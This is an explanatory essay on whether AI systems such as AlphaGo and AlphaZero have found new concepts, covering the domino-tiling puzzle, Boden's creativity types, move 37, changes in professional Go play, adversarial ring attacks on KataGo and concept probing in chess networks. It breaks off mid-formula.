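# Machine-discovered concepts in games and mathematics as evidence that AI can change conceptual frames

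## What would count as a new conceptual frame

Since 2016, artificial intelligence (AI) systems have produced results in games and mathematics that experts did not expect. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of DeepMind, recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that commentators first took a move by the company's AlphaGo program in the board game Go for a mistake. Later systems found chess ideas that grandmasters could learn and mathematical constructions that beat human records. In November 2026, AI helped produce a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the prime numbers. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists the proof among several results from a span of ten days.

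People disagree about whether the machines found new concepts that make old problems look different, or searched very well within limits that people had set. Those limits were the choice of problem, the permitted steps and the standard of success. VentureBeat leans towards the second reading because human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. In May 2026 an AI system refuted an 80-year-old conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. The journalist 张 (2026) reports in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* that the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan calls this a real conceptual advance because the system introduced some small new abstractions on the way. Mullainathan adds that it still combined ideas already in the literature.

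Whether AI can change conceptual frames matters for interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside neural networks. Training shapes a network's behaviour by adjusting a very large number of numerical values, and no programmer writes the rules it follows. Interpretability researchers have no settled vocabulary for explaining this behaviour and no agreed way to score their explanations. A machine that could supply part of the vocabulary would help them more than one that only searches well towards a given goal.

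### The mutilated chessboard

In 1946 the philosopher Max Black posed a puzzle that illustrates the distinction. A chessboard is missing two diagonally opposite corner squares, which leaves 62. Can 31 dominoes cover the board if each covers two neighbouring squares?

Anyone who starts laying dominoes has already accepted a way of stating the problem. The objects are squares and dominoes, the operation is to lay a domino on two free neighbouring squares, and the goal is to cover every square. Together these make up the *frame*, the terms in which people state a problem and describe its solutions. The *search space* is the set of candidates that a person or program can generate and test, here the possible arrangements of dominoes. The *evaluator* is the rule or program that scores a candidate. In the puzzle it checks for bare squares, in Go it uses the result of the game, and in mathematics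 it can be a program that checks every step of a proof.

Within this frame, every attempt leaves at least two squares bare. A program that tries all the arrangements will eventually prove that none works, but the proof applies only to this board.

We can show that the puzzle is impossible by counting colours, without placing any dominoes. Opposite corners of a chessboard have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes would need 31 squares of each.

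This is a *frame change*, meaning that it replaces or extends a frame so that people can state or solve things that the old frame left out or hid. The colours were on the board from the start, but the puzzle's rules don't use them. The solver adds square colour to the objects and counting by colour to the operations, and keeps the same goal.

Logicians have measured how much such an addition can shorten a proof. In 1964 the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed the puzzle as a hard test for automatic provers and wrote it out in formal logic. Resolution, a standard method that derives new statements from pairs of old ones, needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the board when it starts from his formulation. Short proofs exist if the method can introduce extra variables, which name things that the original statement does not mention.

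Shmuel Winograd found a proof that uses a different frame and ignores colour. The top row has seven squares, and horizontal dominoes cover them in pairs, so an odd number of vertical dominoes must reach down into the second row. They leave an odd number of free squares there, and the same argument repeats down the board. There are seven pairs of neighbouring rows, each joined by an odd number of vertical dominoes, so the vertical total is odd. By symmetry the horizontal total is odd too, which makes the sum even, but covering the board takes 31 dominoes. The colour count also doesn't settle every board, because a board with more squares missing can be impossible to cover even when equal numbers of each colour are missing. A good frame is useful for some family of problems, and more than one may work.

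Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, try to state this usefulness exactly. Take a family of problems F and a fixed budget for search. Let L(f) be the length of the shortest solution to problem f that a searcher can find within the budget, and count it as infinite if the searcher finds none. Let L′(f) be the same length after someone adds a new concept, and let c be the length of the concept's own definition. The addition counts as a real extension if two things hold:

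- **Saving:** c + Σ L′(f) < Σ L(f), with both sums over all problems in F. The definition costs less than it saves across the family.
- **Reach:** for some problems in F, L(f) is infinite and L′(f) is finite. The concept brings them within the budget.

The two conditions do not fit together well if read literally, because a single unsolved problem makes the right-hand sum infinite, and the saving then holds automatically if the left-hand side is finite. It is more sensible to apply the saving condition only to problems that were soluble both before and after. The colour count then does well, because its definition takes one line and it proves that dominoes cannot cover any board with two squares of the same colour removed. A similar argument shows that a knight cannot tour the whole chessboard from one corner to the opposite one, and that 1 × 2 × 4 bricks cannot fill a 6 × 6 × 6 box.

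The puzzle also illustrates what Cao and Yang call the verifier gap, the difficulty of judging a new concept by the standards of the old frame. An evaluator that counts covered squares would give the colouring idea no score, because the idea is not an arrangement of dominoes. Some of a concept's value appears only in problems that people learn to pose later.

In July 2026, before that autumn's proofs, Cao and Yang judged that most AI systems work inside frames that people supply. They count DreamCoder as a limited exception. This program saves recurring fragments of its own solutions as reusable functions and applies them to later tasks, but people still supply the tasks and the evaluator.

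### Boden's three kinds of creativity

Most of the literature on machine creativity borrows its terms from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, whose *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) distinguishes three ways of producing new ideas.

*Combinational* creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as William Harvey did when he described the heart as a pump. *Exploratory* creativity works within an accepted style of thinking, or "conceptual space", whose rules determine what belongs to it. If chemists assume that organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms, a chemist who works out a new string is exploring. *Transformational* creativity changes or drops one of these rules, so that people can have ideas they could not have had before. Friedrich von Kekulé did this by proposing that the carbon atoms of benzene form a ring, which opened the field of aromatic chemistry.

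Transformation is the closest of the three to a frame change, but not identical to one. The colouring proof changes the frame of the domino puzzle, yet it uses only colours and counting, so a sceptic could classify it as combination. The scheme in *Universe of Thoughts* (2025), a method for getting more creative reasoning out of language models, fits the puzzle better. The model keeps the task's requirements fixed, proposes a different set of working assumptions, and looks for a solution under them. The method keeps only changes that leave the original task and its core difficulty intact, which rules out changing the goal. By that standard, the colouring proof is a transformation.

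Boden concedes that no sharp line separates exploration from transformation. Any change to the rules, however slight, permits something that was impossible before, and even an amateur painter adjusts the style a teacher passed on. Boden would count small adjustments as exploration, so someone must judge in each case whether a change is superficial or fundamental. One objection is that transformation is only exploration at a higher level, among sets of rules.

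*Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) classes AlphaGo's move as exploratory, because it obeys the rules of Go, and classes relativity and non-Euclidean geometry as transformational. The move's classification depends on which rules define the space. No legal move can be transformational if these are only the rules of the game, but one might be if they include what professionals regard as sound play.

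Experiments have not settled such questions, partly because there is no agreed test. *The transformational creativity hypothesis*, a paper on how to make Boden's account testable, starts from the need to define a conceptual space more precisely. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, call the problem of testing for transformation open and perhaps unsolvable. One existing test trains a system on examples that vary in n dimensions, then gives it examples that vary in n + 1. But someone has to design the extra dimension, and doing that for one field after another would itself take transformational creativity.

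Franceschelli and Musolesi nevertheless hold that agents built on language models combine and explore but do not transform. A language model produces text by predicting what is likely to come next, given the human writing it learned from. An agent can write new tools for itself, but they argue that it remains within human limits because the same model writes the tools. They grant that a long chain of likely steps can add up to a surprising combination, but they think transformation needs at least one step that breaks the norms. They argue for this from how the models work and do not test it. They were also writing in April 2026, before the year's main mathematical results. Their argument does not apply to a system such as AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor, which learned Go from random play without any human games.

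The argument is right that a system's output alone may not settle whether a conceptual frame is new. *Evaluating AI Musical Creativity* (2026) describes a design system whose makers claimed it was transformationally creative. The system recombined its users' inputs by fixed rules and kept their structures, so the changes were superficial. Seeing this requires looking at how the system works.

### Two higher bars

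Hassabis writes that AlphaGo's discovery of a new strategy in Go was impressive, but that original invention would mean inventing a game as deep, elegant and worthy of study as Go. AlphaGo had the rules of Go and a result to learn from at the end of every game, whereas an inventor of games has to choose the rules and the goal. No program can score depth or elegance the way it can count a win, and people may need to play a game for years to find out whether it is any good.

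The other bar comes from physics. 张 reports that at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Hassabis proposed training a language model only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, Albert Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Hassabis offers this "Einstein Test" as a test of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and now expects such a system within two to three years.

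Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, explains why relativity is such a demanding example. Newton's theory of gravity was extremely accurate, and the one known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers tried to explain with an undiscovered planet, so there was no large body of anomalous data to generalise from. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, concludes that Einstein needed *abduction*, the invention of an explanation that the data do not force. Zahavy argues that language models are structurally incapable of abduction, though they could plausibly derive the theorems if given Einstein's assumptions. The position paper rests on a single historical case, and its claim about structure depends on the view that Einstein reached his assumptions through imagined physical experience and that text cannot supply such experience.

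Early attempts at such tests have failed, though they are weak evidence about the best systems. 张 describes a model that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. When given the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once wrote that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it mostly imitated the language of old physics. Hla had also given it the thought experiment of a person in a closed lift, a starting point for general relativity, so even a success would have been partly his. Another team found that its model, which had a 1930 cutoff, could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s, a sign that later text had leaked into the training data.

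Both standards are too strict to sort the cases in games and mathematics. The colouring proof would meet neither, even though it is a very clear change of frame. Boden makes the related point that most of what celebrated artists and scientists do is exploration, and that even Mozart spent most of his time in conceptual spaces that rarer moments of transformation had opened.

### Four questions for each case

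Lower and more specific tests are therefore more useful. Four questions can be put to any machine result:

- What did people fix in advance?
- Can existing vocabulary describe the result?
- Do people or machines reuse the new idea on other problems?
- Can someone learn it without repeating the search?

People can fix the goal, the form that a candidate must take, the evaluator and any hints in advance. A fixed goal still allows a frame change, as in the domino puzzle, whose goal Black fixed. Fixing the form of a candidate is more restrictive, because a program that can output only arrangements of dominoes will never output the colouring argument.

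Mathematicians can nearly always write a proof in older vocabulary by replacing each defined term with its definition. How much longer the proof becomes is therefore more informative than whether it can be rewritten, as when the extra variables are removed from a resolution proof. Cao and Yang also count a new meaning for an existing word as a new concept, if that meaning is stable.

Reuse distinguishes a concept from a lucky answer. Mullainathan and colleagues gave a model many simulated planetary systems, all of which obeyed Newton's law of gravity, and looked for that law in what the model had learned. According to 张, they found a different incorrect law for each system. The model had learned something about the orbits, but nothing that carried over from one system to the next as Newton's law does. It may be too early to tell whether a recent result can be reused, since other people need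 time to try the idea elsewhere.

The domino puzzle is the clearest example of learning an idea without repeating the search. A complete list of failed arrangements would prove that the puzzle is impossible, but checking every line would not prepare a reader for the next board. The colour count takes a minute to explain, and the reader can then use it on other boards without help. When people fail to learn a machine's idea, the result is harder to interpret, because there may have been no idea to learn or nobody may yet have found a way to teach it.

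## How AlphaGo found move 37, and what Go players learned afterwards

People fixed Go's board, rules and goal centuries before any computer played it. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19 × 19 grid. A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A position offers about 250 legal moves and a game runs to 150 moves or more, so no program can check every continuation. Hassabis puts the number of possible positions at 10¹⁷⁰.

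Players cope with this by forming opinions about good *shape*, meaning which arrangements of stones tend to work well. They get these opinions from teachers, proverbs and records of old games. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one in Seoul. One of its moves went against what professionals had learned about shape.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

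*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. The version that played Lee had larger networks but the same basic design.

The *policy network* proposes moves by giving each legal move in a board position a probability. DeepMind first trained it to predict the next move in 30 million positions from expert games on an internet server. It predicted the expert's move in 57% of positions outside the training set, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system.

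Predicting human moves is a different goal from winning, so the team then had a copy of the network play against its own earlier versions. After each game, training made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. This *self-play* produced a network that beat the original in more than 80% of games. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program of the time, without looking ahead, while Pachi ran 100,000 simulations for every move.

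The *value network* takes a position and estimates who will win. When it was trained on complete human games, it memorised their results, because successive positions differ by a single stone but share one result. Its error was 0.19 on games it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. The team then trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game, and the errors became 0.226 on positions it had seen and 0.234 on new ones. The network learned to judge who was ahead from games between programs that had first been trained to imitate human play.

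*Monte Carlo tree search* combines the two networks. It builds a tree of possible continuations by running many simulations from the current position. At each step of a simulation, the program follows the move *a* with the highest value of

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √n / (1 + N(a))

Here Q(a) is the average result of earlier simulations through move a, P(a) is the policy network's probability for the move, and N(a) is the number of simulations that have included it. The number n counts all simulations through the position, and the constant c sets how much the program explores. When a simulation reaches a new position, the program evaluates it with the value network and by playing the game out quickly with a cruder policy. It then averages the two results and uses that average to update Q for every move along the path. When its search time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it simulated most often.

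The team used the network trained on human games for P, even though the self-play version was stronger. The human-trained network worked better inside the search, presumably because people consider a varied set of promising moves while the self-play network concentrated on one. P is therefore a forecast of what a strong human would play.

### Move 37 and move 78

Move 37 of the second game was a *shoulder hit*, a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing stone, on the side towards the centre, to press it towards the edge. Players usually play a shoulder hit on the fourth line from the edge against a stone on the third, which gives the opponent a narrow strip of territory and the attacker influence over the centre. AlphaGo played it on the fifth line against a stone on the fourth, and professionals had learned that this gives away too much territory. Michael Redmond, a professional commenting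 live, put the stone on the demonstration board and then moved it, because he assumed someone had relayed the move wrongly. Lee took almost 15 minutes to answer.

DeepMind's researchers looked up P, the estimated probability that a human expert would play move 37, and found a value of about one in ten thousand. This figure doesn't measure who was likely to win after the move, though people sometimes describe it as AlphaGo's evaluation of the move.

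An example with invented numbers shows how the search can override such a forecast. Suppose c is 5, a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, and nearly all simulations have gone through a conventional move with P = 0.5 and an average result of +0.1. An untried move with P = 0.0001 starts with Q = 0 and a bonus of 0.0005 × √n. After about 50,000 simulations, this bonus exceeds the conventional move's total, and the program tries the strange move. If the result is poor, the program returns to the conventional move for a long while. If the result is +0.2, the strange move's Q alone exceeds the conventional move's total, and later simulations keep going through the strange move for as long as its average holds up. A low P delays the first try of a good move, but the program will still try it if the position gets enough simulations.

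Hassabis writes that move 37 proved decisive because the stone was in exactly the right place about a hundred moves later. But KataGo, a later open-source program much stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016, rates it as good but not the only good move, and its estimate of the winning chances hardly changes around that point. KataGo also rates Lee's reply as sound.

AlphaGo needed search to overcome a forecast based on human play. KataGo learned mainly from self-play, and a recent version of its policy network gives move 37 a probability of about 25% before any search. The continuations are not especially hard to calculate, but it is difficult to judge whether the resulting shapes will be valuable 50 or 100 moves later. Move 37 therefore seems to reflect a difference in judgement more than deep calculation.

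In game four, Lee played a comparably surprising move when he wedged a stone between AlphaGo's stones in the centre at move 78. AlphaGo had also given this move a probability of about one in ten thousand. It replied badly, but its estimate of its chances of winning stayed high until about move 87. Lee won the game, his only win of the match.

The formula suggests why the same low figure did more harm here. Move 37 was available in the current position, so AlphaGo could try it in every simulation. Before Lee played move 78, it lay further down the tree, where each position gets only a share of the simulations, and AlphaGo probably examined it very little. That can explain why AlphaGo was unprepared for the move, but not why it still chose a bad reply after Lee played it. It must also have misjudged the fight.

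### AlphaGo Zero and the corner sequences

By January 2017, an updated AlphaGo had won 60 unofficial online games without a loss against leading players, including the world champion Ke Jie (Fortune, 2017). Later that year, DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a successor that learned without human games.

AlphaGo Zero used one network both to propose moves and to estimate the winner. In every position of its self-play games, a tree search produced better move probabilities than the network alone. Training then adjusted the network to match the search's probabilities and the game's actual result, and the improved network guided the next round of searches. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none.

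AlphaGo Zero's openings served as a check on human theory. A *joseki* is a standard sequence of moves in a corner that players consider fair to both sides. AlphaGo Zero discovered several well-known joseki on its own, which suggests that much of human opening theory reflects the game itself. It played some of them often for a while, then switched to variations that professionals had not used, so other parts of the theory may have survived because strong players kept teaching them to one another. AlphaGo Zero also learned in a different order from humans. It learned *ladders*, the zigzag chases taught in beginners' first lessons, surprisingly late in training.

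At first, people expected to learn from such programs by copying their new sequences. In an August 2026 interview in Lantz's *Go Lives*, the American Go teacher Nate Morse described a more general lesson. A player can leave any standard sequence at any move if a move elsewhere on the board is worth more. A player who understands this can start sequences in several corners, break them off and reorder them until the opponent's standard replies no longer fit together.

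Go players learned from the programs to consider *tenuki*, leaving a local sequence to play elsewhere, far more often. This is the best candidate in Go for an idea that people learned without repeating the search. It applies to positions that no program has ever shown to a player, as the colour count applies to other boards. But it needed no new vocabulary, because players already had the word *tenuki*.

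### Did professionals get better?

*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) measured how professional play changed, using more than 5.8 million moves from games played between 1950 and 2021. KataGo evaluated each move using 10,000 simulated continuations. A move's quality score is 100 minus the percentage points of winning chance the player lost by not choosing KataGo's preferred move. If the preferred move gave a 52% chance of winning and the player's move gave 49%, the player's move scores 97.

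To measure novelty, the researchers found the first move in each game that made its sequence of moves different from every earlier game in the data. They subtracted that move's number from 60, so a game whose sequence becomes new at move 10 scores 50. They used only the first 60 moves of each game because their earlier work suggested that players learned from AI mostly in that phase.

The quality of players' moves stayed almost flat for 66 years, then rose after strong Go programs appeared in 2016 and 2017. Novelty rose sharply at the same time, even though the growing record of old games should have made new moves appear later in games. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021) found a similar improvement in 750,990 moves by 1,242 professionals after the first public release of such a program. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, but the long flat period makes the programs the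 most likely one.

People have overstated the effect. Karlsson wrote in a blog post that after a few years the weakest professionals played better than the strongest had before AI. Karlsson later added a correction. The graph behind this claim showed the average for all players and the uncertainty around that average, so it didn't show how well the weakest or the strongest played.

Shin and colleagues also ran a regression, which estimates the separate contributions of several factors, on whether new moves had improved more than others. It takes account of who played the move and how far into the game it came. Adding up its coefficients gives these average quality scores, in percentage points of winning chance, relative to ordinary moves before AI:

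| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| First new move of a game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

Before AlphaGo, new moves were clearly worse than other moves, and afterwards they were almost as good. New moves improved by 1.11 points and the others by 0.60. However, each game contains only one new move among the 60 or so in the data, so almost all of the total improvement came from moves that the study does not count as new. New ideas may also have improved the moves that followed them, but the regression does not show this. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement.

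According to tuesdaybornwhale, a critic of the study, in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, White's winning chance on an empty board rises from 44% to 60% when White's compensation for moving second goes up by one point of territory. At that rate, the study's improvement of 0.6 percentage points per move is worth roughly 0.04 points of territory, or a little over one point for each player across the first 60 moves. That is a small gain, though Morse says a one-point mistake is almost severe at the very top level.

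### Principles or memorised moves

A player could raise both measures by memorising KataGo's moves, so Shin and colleagues tested whether memorisation explained the rise. When they removed the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's first choice, the quality of the remaining moves still rose. The quality of moves 21 to 50 rose too, even though 99% of games no longer match any earlier recorded game by move 21. Quality also rose in replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line, where a memorised sequence should no longer apply.

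To test whether novelty had risen because players were copying AI moves, they generated 600,000 moves from games a program played against itself and added them to the data as if they predated the AI era. Moves copied from such games would then no longer count as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

tuesdaybornwhale, who plays Go competitively, objects that these tests look for the wrong kind of memory. Chess players can memorise whole positions, but Go players memorise local sequences, which they combine in different corners while the centre is still empty. One of the critic's own games differed from all 80,000 games in a database by move 7. Yet up to move 36 neither player had made a move that they had not memorised in its local setting. An opening position also tends to offer more than ten moves of nearly equal value, so a move can differ from KataGo's first choice and still come from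 memory.

The critic, tuesdaybornwhale, also argues that professionals copy patterns without understanding them well enough to use them later in the game, when the result is decided. A full game lasts about 240 moves, and the earlier study by members of the same group found no improvement after move 60.

The objection weakens the tests because players may have memorised local sequences, even though the tests make it unlikely that they memorised whole-board ones. But it does not show that players learned no principles, because combining memorised corner sequences well requires judging the whole board, the skill Morse describes. Fights in the middle of the game also vary more than openings do, so a principle about openings might not help there even if players understand it fully. None of these studies includes a more direct test, which would compare players who trained with programs and players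 who did not on positions where a familiar corner sequence is wrong because of stones elsewhere.

### Ten years of training with programs

Professionals quickly adopted Go programs. Facebook AI (2019) quoted a claim that almost every competitive professional in Korea was already analysing games with the Go program it had released. The 2026 article *AI Is Rewiring How the World's Best Go Players Think* reported that players train to copy a program's moves as closely as they can instead of inventing their own, even when they don't understand the reasons for those moves.

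Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* adds that the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, matches the programs' choices more than 37% of the time. A match rate near 40% does not in itself show that a player depends on the programs, because in the data of Shin and colleagues, about 40% of professional opening moves since 1950 matched KataGo's first choice. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the second covers only openings.

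The evidence of dependence among amateurs is more direct, though anecdotal. The critic mentioned above, who has taught at an online Go school since 2020, estimates in *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI* that about half of the students secretly used a program in at least one game and that one in ten did so habitually. The games carried no prizes or ratings. Many students had got stuck on a hard move and looked at the program on their other screen, while others wanted to avoid looking incompetent. In interviews they insisted that they had kept artistic control and were still learning. The teacher thinks they were wrong, and compares them with mathematics students who can follow every line of a proof but are lost when an exam asks for something slightly different.

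Morse is more optimistic and distinguishes between ways of using a program. Weaker players often use it to look up the best move. A stronger player can form a theory, predict that a move will gain half a point, and check the estimate against the program's. If the program shows a loss of three points instead, the player can try to work out why. Morse thinks that professionals now rely less on long memorised sequences and more on opening principles, but that top players no longer use most of what they learn from AI in games against people.

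In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, a head start worth about 18 points of territory. He lost the first game and won the second by 4.5 points. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) explains that he opened with the "flying knife", a very large joseki, to use up space on the board and leave KataGo less room to catch up. Morse says that Shin had memorised the correct replies from KataGo itself. His plan depended on both these memorised moves and his understanding of his opponent and the handicap.

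He won the last game by 11.5 points, and with it the match, as 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reported. The conditions favoured him. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns, while he had five hours per game. Morse also suspects that the organisers had turned down settings that make KataGo play more aggressively in handicap games.

Morse thinks Shin Jin-seo calculated sequences better than KataGo in all three games, but KataGo judged positions better. A human can work out that two lines both lead to a comfortable win and still not know which is better. If he is right, people have learned some of the programs' moves and a few of their principles, but much less of the judgement that produced move 37.

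### Encircled groups

A program can play Go at a superhuman level and still misjudge some positions. Tony Wang and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It plays ordinary Go badly, yet it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It gets KataGo to form a ring around a group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo rates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. The attack could succeed even when KataGo ran ten million simulations per move.

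One co-author, an experienced Go player, learned the method and used it without a computer to win convincingly against several superhuman programs. This machine-discovered idea meets two of the tests from the domino puzzle better than move 37 does. A person can learn it without repeating the search, and it works against opponents other than the one the attacker trained on. However, it exploits weaknesses of Go programs and would be of little use against a competent human.

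KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new attacker, trained against the defended version of May 2024, built a larger, oblong ring and won 56% of games when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations per move. The original attacker had won far more often against the undefended program, so the defence made attacks harder but did not remove the weakness. The researchers also tried repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and separately a different network architecture, but newly trained attackers beat both.

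Morse said in 2026 that the ring attack no longer works, because further training had covered those positions. He expects there are many other weaknesses, most of them harder for people to understand. This agrees with the 2024 results, in which retraining helped against known attacks but a new attacker found another.

The attacks are good evidence that KataGo lacked a general concept of when a group is safe. A human player who understands capture can apply that understanding to a ring as easily as to any other shape. KataGo's way of judging safety worked in positions from normal play but failed outside them, much like the planetary model that found a different law for each system.

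Morse finds such attacks uninteresting because any player makes mistakes if someone hunts for them long enough. That is a fair point about playing strength, but it matters less for the question of concepts, because misjudging whether a group can live is a far more basic error than misjudging a point or two. Still, the attacks do not undermine move 37, which did not depend on a ring and which later programs also rate as good.

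### What AlphaGo changed

AlphaGo could output only legal moves, and its training rewarded only winning. Move 37 is therefore exploratory in Boden's sense if judged only by the rules of Go, and it falls well short of Hassabis's standard of inventing a game.

Before AlphaGo, professional Go players described positions in terms of shape, territory and influence, and made judgments based on these descriptions, such as that a shoulder hit on the fifth line gives away too much. These judgments determined which moves they would consider. AlphaGo started with a prediction of the moves humans would play, but its search overrode that prediction when simulated results favoured other moves. AlphaGo Zero did not use predictions of human moves. Players afterwards gave up some joseki (standard corner sequences) and became more willing to abandon others halfway. Their conceptual frame therefore changed,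 if a frame includes a community's settled view of which moves are worth considering.

However, move 37 added no objects or operations to the frame, unlike the colour count in the domino puzzle. Players could already describe it completely as a shoulder hit on the fifth line. The colouring argument also includes a reason that anyone can check, whereas AlphaGo gave only a move and an estimate of its chances of winning. Professionals can now say that the resulting shapes are good, but this restates the estimate in words and would not help a student recognise when a fifth-line shoulder hit is a mistake.

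The evidence therefore best fits the view that players corrected their judgements within an existing frame. The habit of weighing every local sequence against the whole board goes further, because players can state it and reuse it, but people drew that lesson themselves from many machine games. The game records show which moves AlphaGo chose, but not what its networks represented when they favoured one shape over another. Researchers later investigated this kind of question in AlphaZero's chess.

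## How researchers extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that applies AlphaGo Zero's method to chess, shogi and Go, so it learned chess without any human games. Its neural network processes a position through 20 main layers to produce move probabilities and an estimate of the result. Each layer passes 16,384 numbers, called its *activations*, to the next. If AlphaZero has concepts of its own, researchers would look for them in these activations.

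### Probing for human concepts

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for concepts that people already have. They defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to each position. The "bishop pair" function, for example, is 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. More complex functions came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose programmers had written formulas for ideas such as king safety (how well each king is protected from attack). The researchers added 116 functions of their own.

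For each concept, they trained a *linear probe* on every layer at many stages of AlphaZero's training. For a concept that varies continuously, the probe is a weighted sum of one layer's activations z, plus a constant b:

g(z) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₆₃₈₄z₁₆₃₈₄ + b

The researchers chose the weights w to bring g(z) as close as possible to the concept's value in 100,000 positions from human games, with a penalty on large weights that kept most of them at zero. They did not change AlphaZero's own network. They scored the probe on 30,000 other positions. A score (r²) of 1 means the probe predicts the concept perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than always guessing the average.

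Probes could predict many human concepts from AlphaZero's activations. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in a longer preprint with the same title, report scores above 0.75 for Stockfish's overall evaluation, after ten layers and 64,000 of the million training steps. Scores for king safety rose sharply at around 32,000 steps. For most concepts, probes did badly on the raw position and on an untrained network, and probes for random numbers failed everywhere, so training had made the concepts easier to predict from the network.

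The researchers also tried to predict AlphaZero's estimate of a game's result from Stockfish's concepts. Material, the total value of a player's pieces, mattered early in training, and king safety gained substantial weight only from about 32,000 steps. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, compared games between successive versions before seeing the other results. He thought the main difference between the versions at 32,000 and 64,000 steps was their understanding of king safety. The later version won 79 of the 100 games between them and lost one.

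AlphaZero learned something that tracks king safety through self-play, without any human examples. This suggests that some human chess concepts reflect the game itself. AlphaGo Zero's rediscovery of standard corner sequences suggested the same about Go.

A probe may succeed by detecting something that tends to occur alongside a concept, so its success does not show that the network uses the concept. It is difficult to test for this by changing one concept while holding the others fixed. For example, if a queen shields its king from an attacker, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check.

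*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, by Lovering, Forde and colleagues, addressed part of this problem in Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite edges of the board. The researchers combined probes with positions that an AlphaZero-type program could win only by using a particular pattern. By the end of training, the program could use all the helpful patterns they tested. Its tree search found these patterns before the network learned to encode them. The researchers did not test whether failing to encode a pattern caused the program to fail to use it.

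Probes can also detect only concepts that people have defined. For most chess concepts, probe scores rose through the early layers and then levelled off or fell. McGrath and colleagues also split the activations into recurring patterns without using human labels, but could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers.

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found a similar decline in a different chess network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, and its deeper layers with only 50–65%. The researchers describe the deeper representations as alien, but the network may instead use the information and then discard it, or store it in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover. The decline is therefore only weak evidence of unfamiliar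 concepts.

### Contrasting a good line with a worse one

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) set out to find concepts that people had not defined. They write H for what humans know and M for what machines know. A *machine-only concept* belongs to M − H, the part of M outside H.

They give AlphaGo's move 37 as an example, although Go players could describe that move in existing terms. Their category of machine-only concepts is broader than a frame change because it includes new connections between known ideas as well as new ideas. A machine-only concept could therefore be purely combinational in Boden's sense.

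Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with some task and contains nothing superfluous. They represent it by a *concept vector* v, a list with one weight for each activation in a layer. To measure how strongly the concept is present in a position, they multiply each activation by its weight and add up the results. This sum is the *inner product* v · z, where z is the list of activations for that position.

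The method so far resembles training a probe, which requires labeling each training position with the concept's value. Nobody can provide those labels for an unknown concept, so Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's own preferences instead.

AlphaZero's search tree contains the line of play it rates highest and many lines it rates lower. If it rates a line highest because of some plan, the concept behind the plan should be more strongly present along that line than along the others. If the plan prevents something, such as the loss of a piece, what it prevents should be less present along that line than along the others.

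AlphaZero may also choose more or less arbitrarily between two equally good lines, so the researchers ignored pairs that the search rated about equally. In their 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, they kept only pairs that differed by at least 0.20 in estimated value or 10% in the number of simulations.

For a plan that promotes a concept, the method solves this problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every step t up to T

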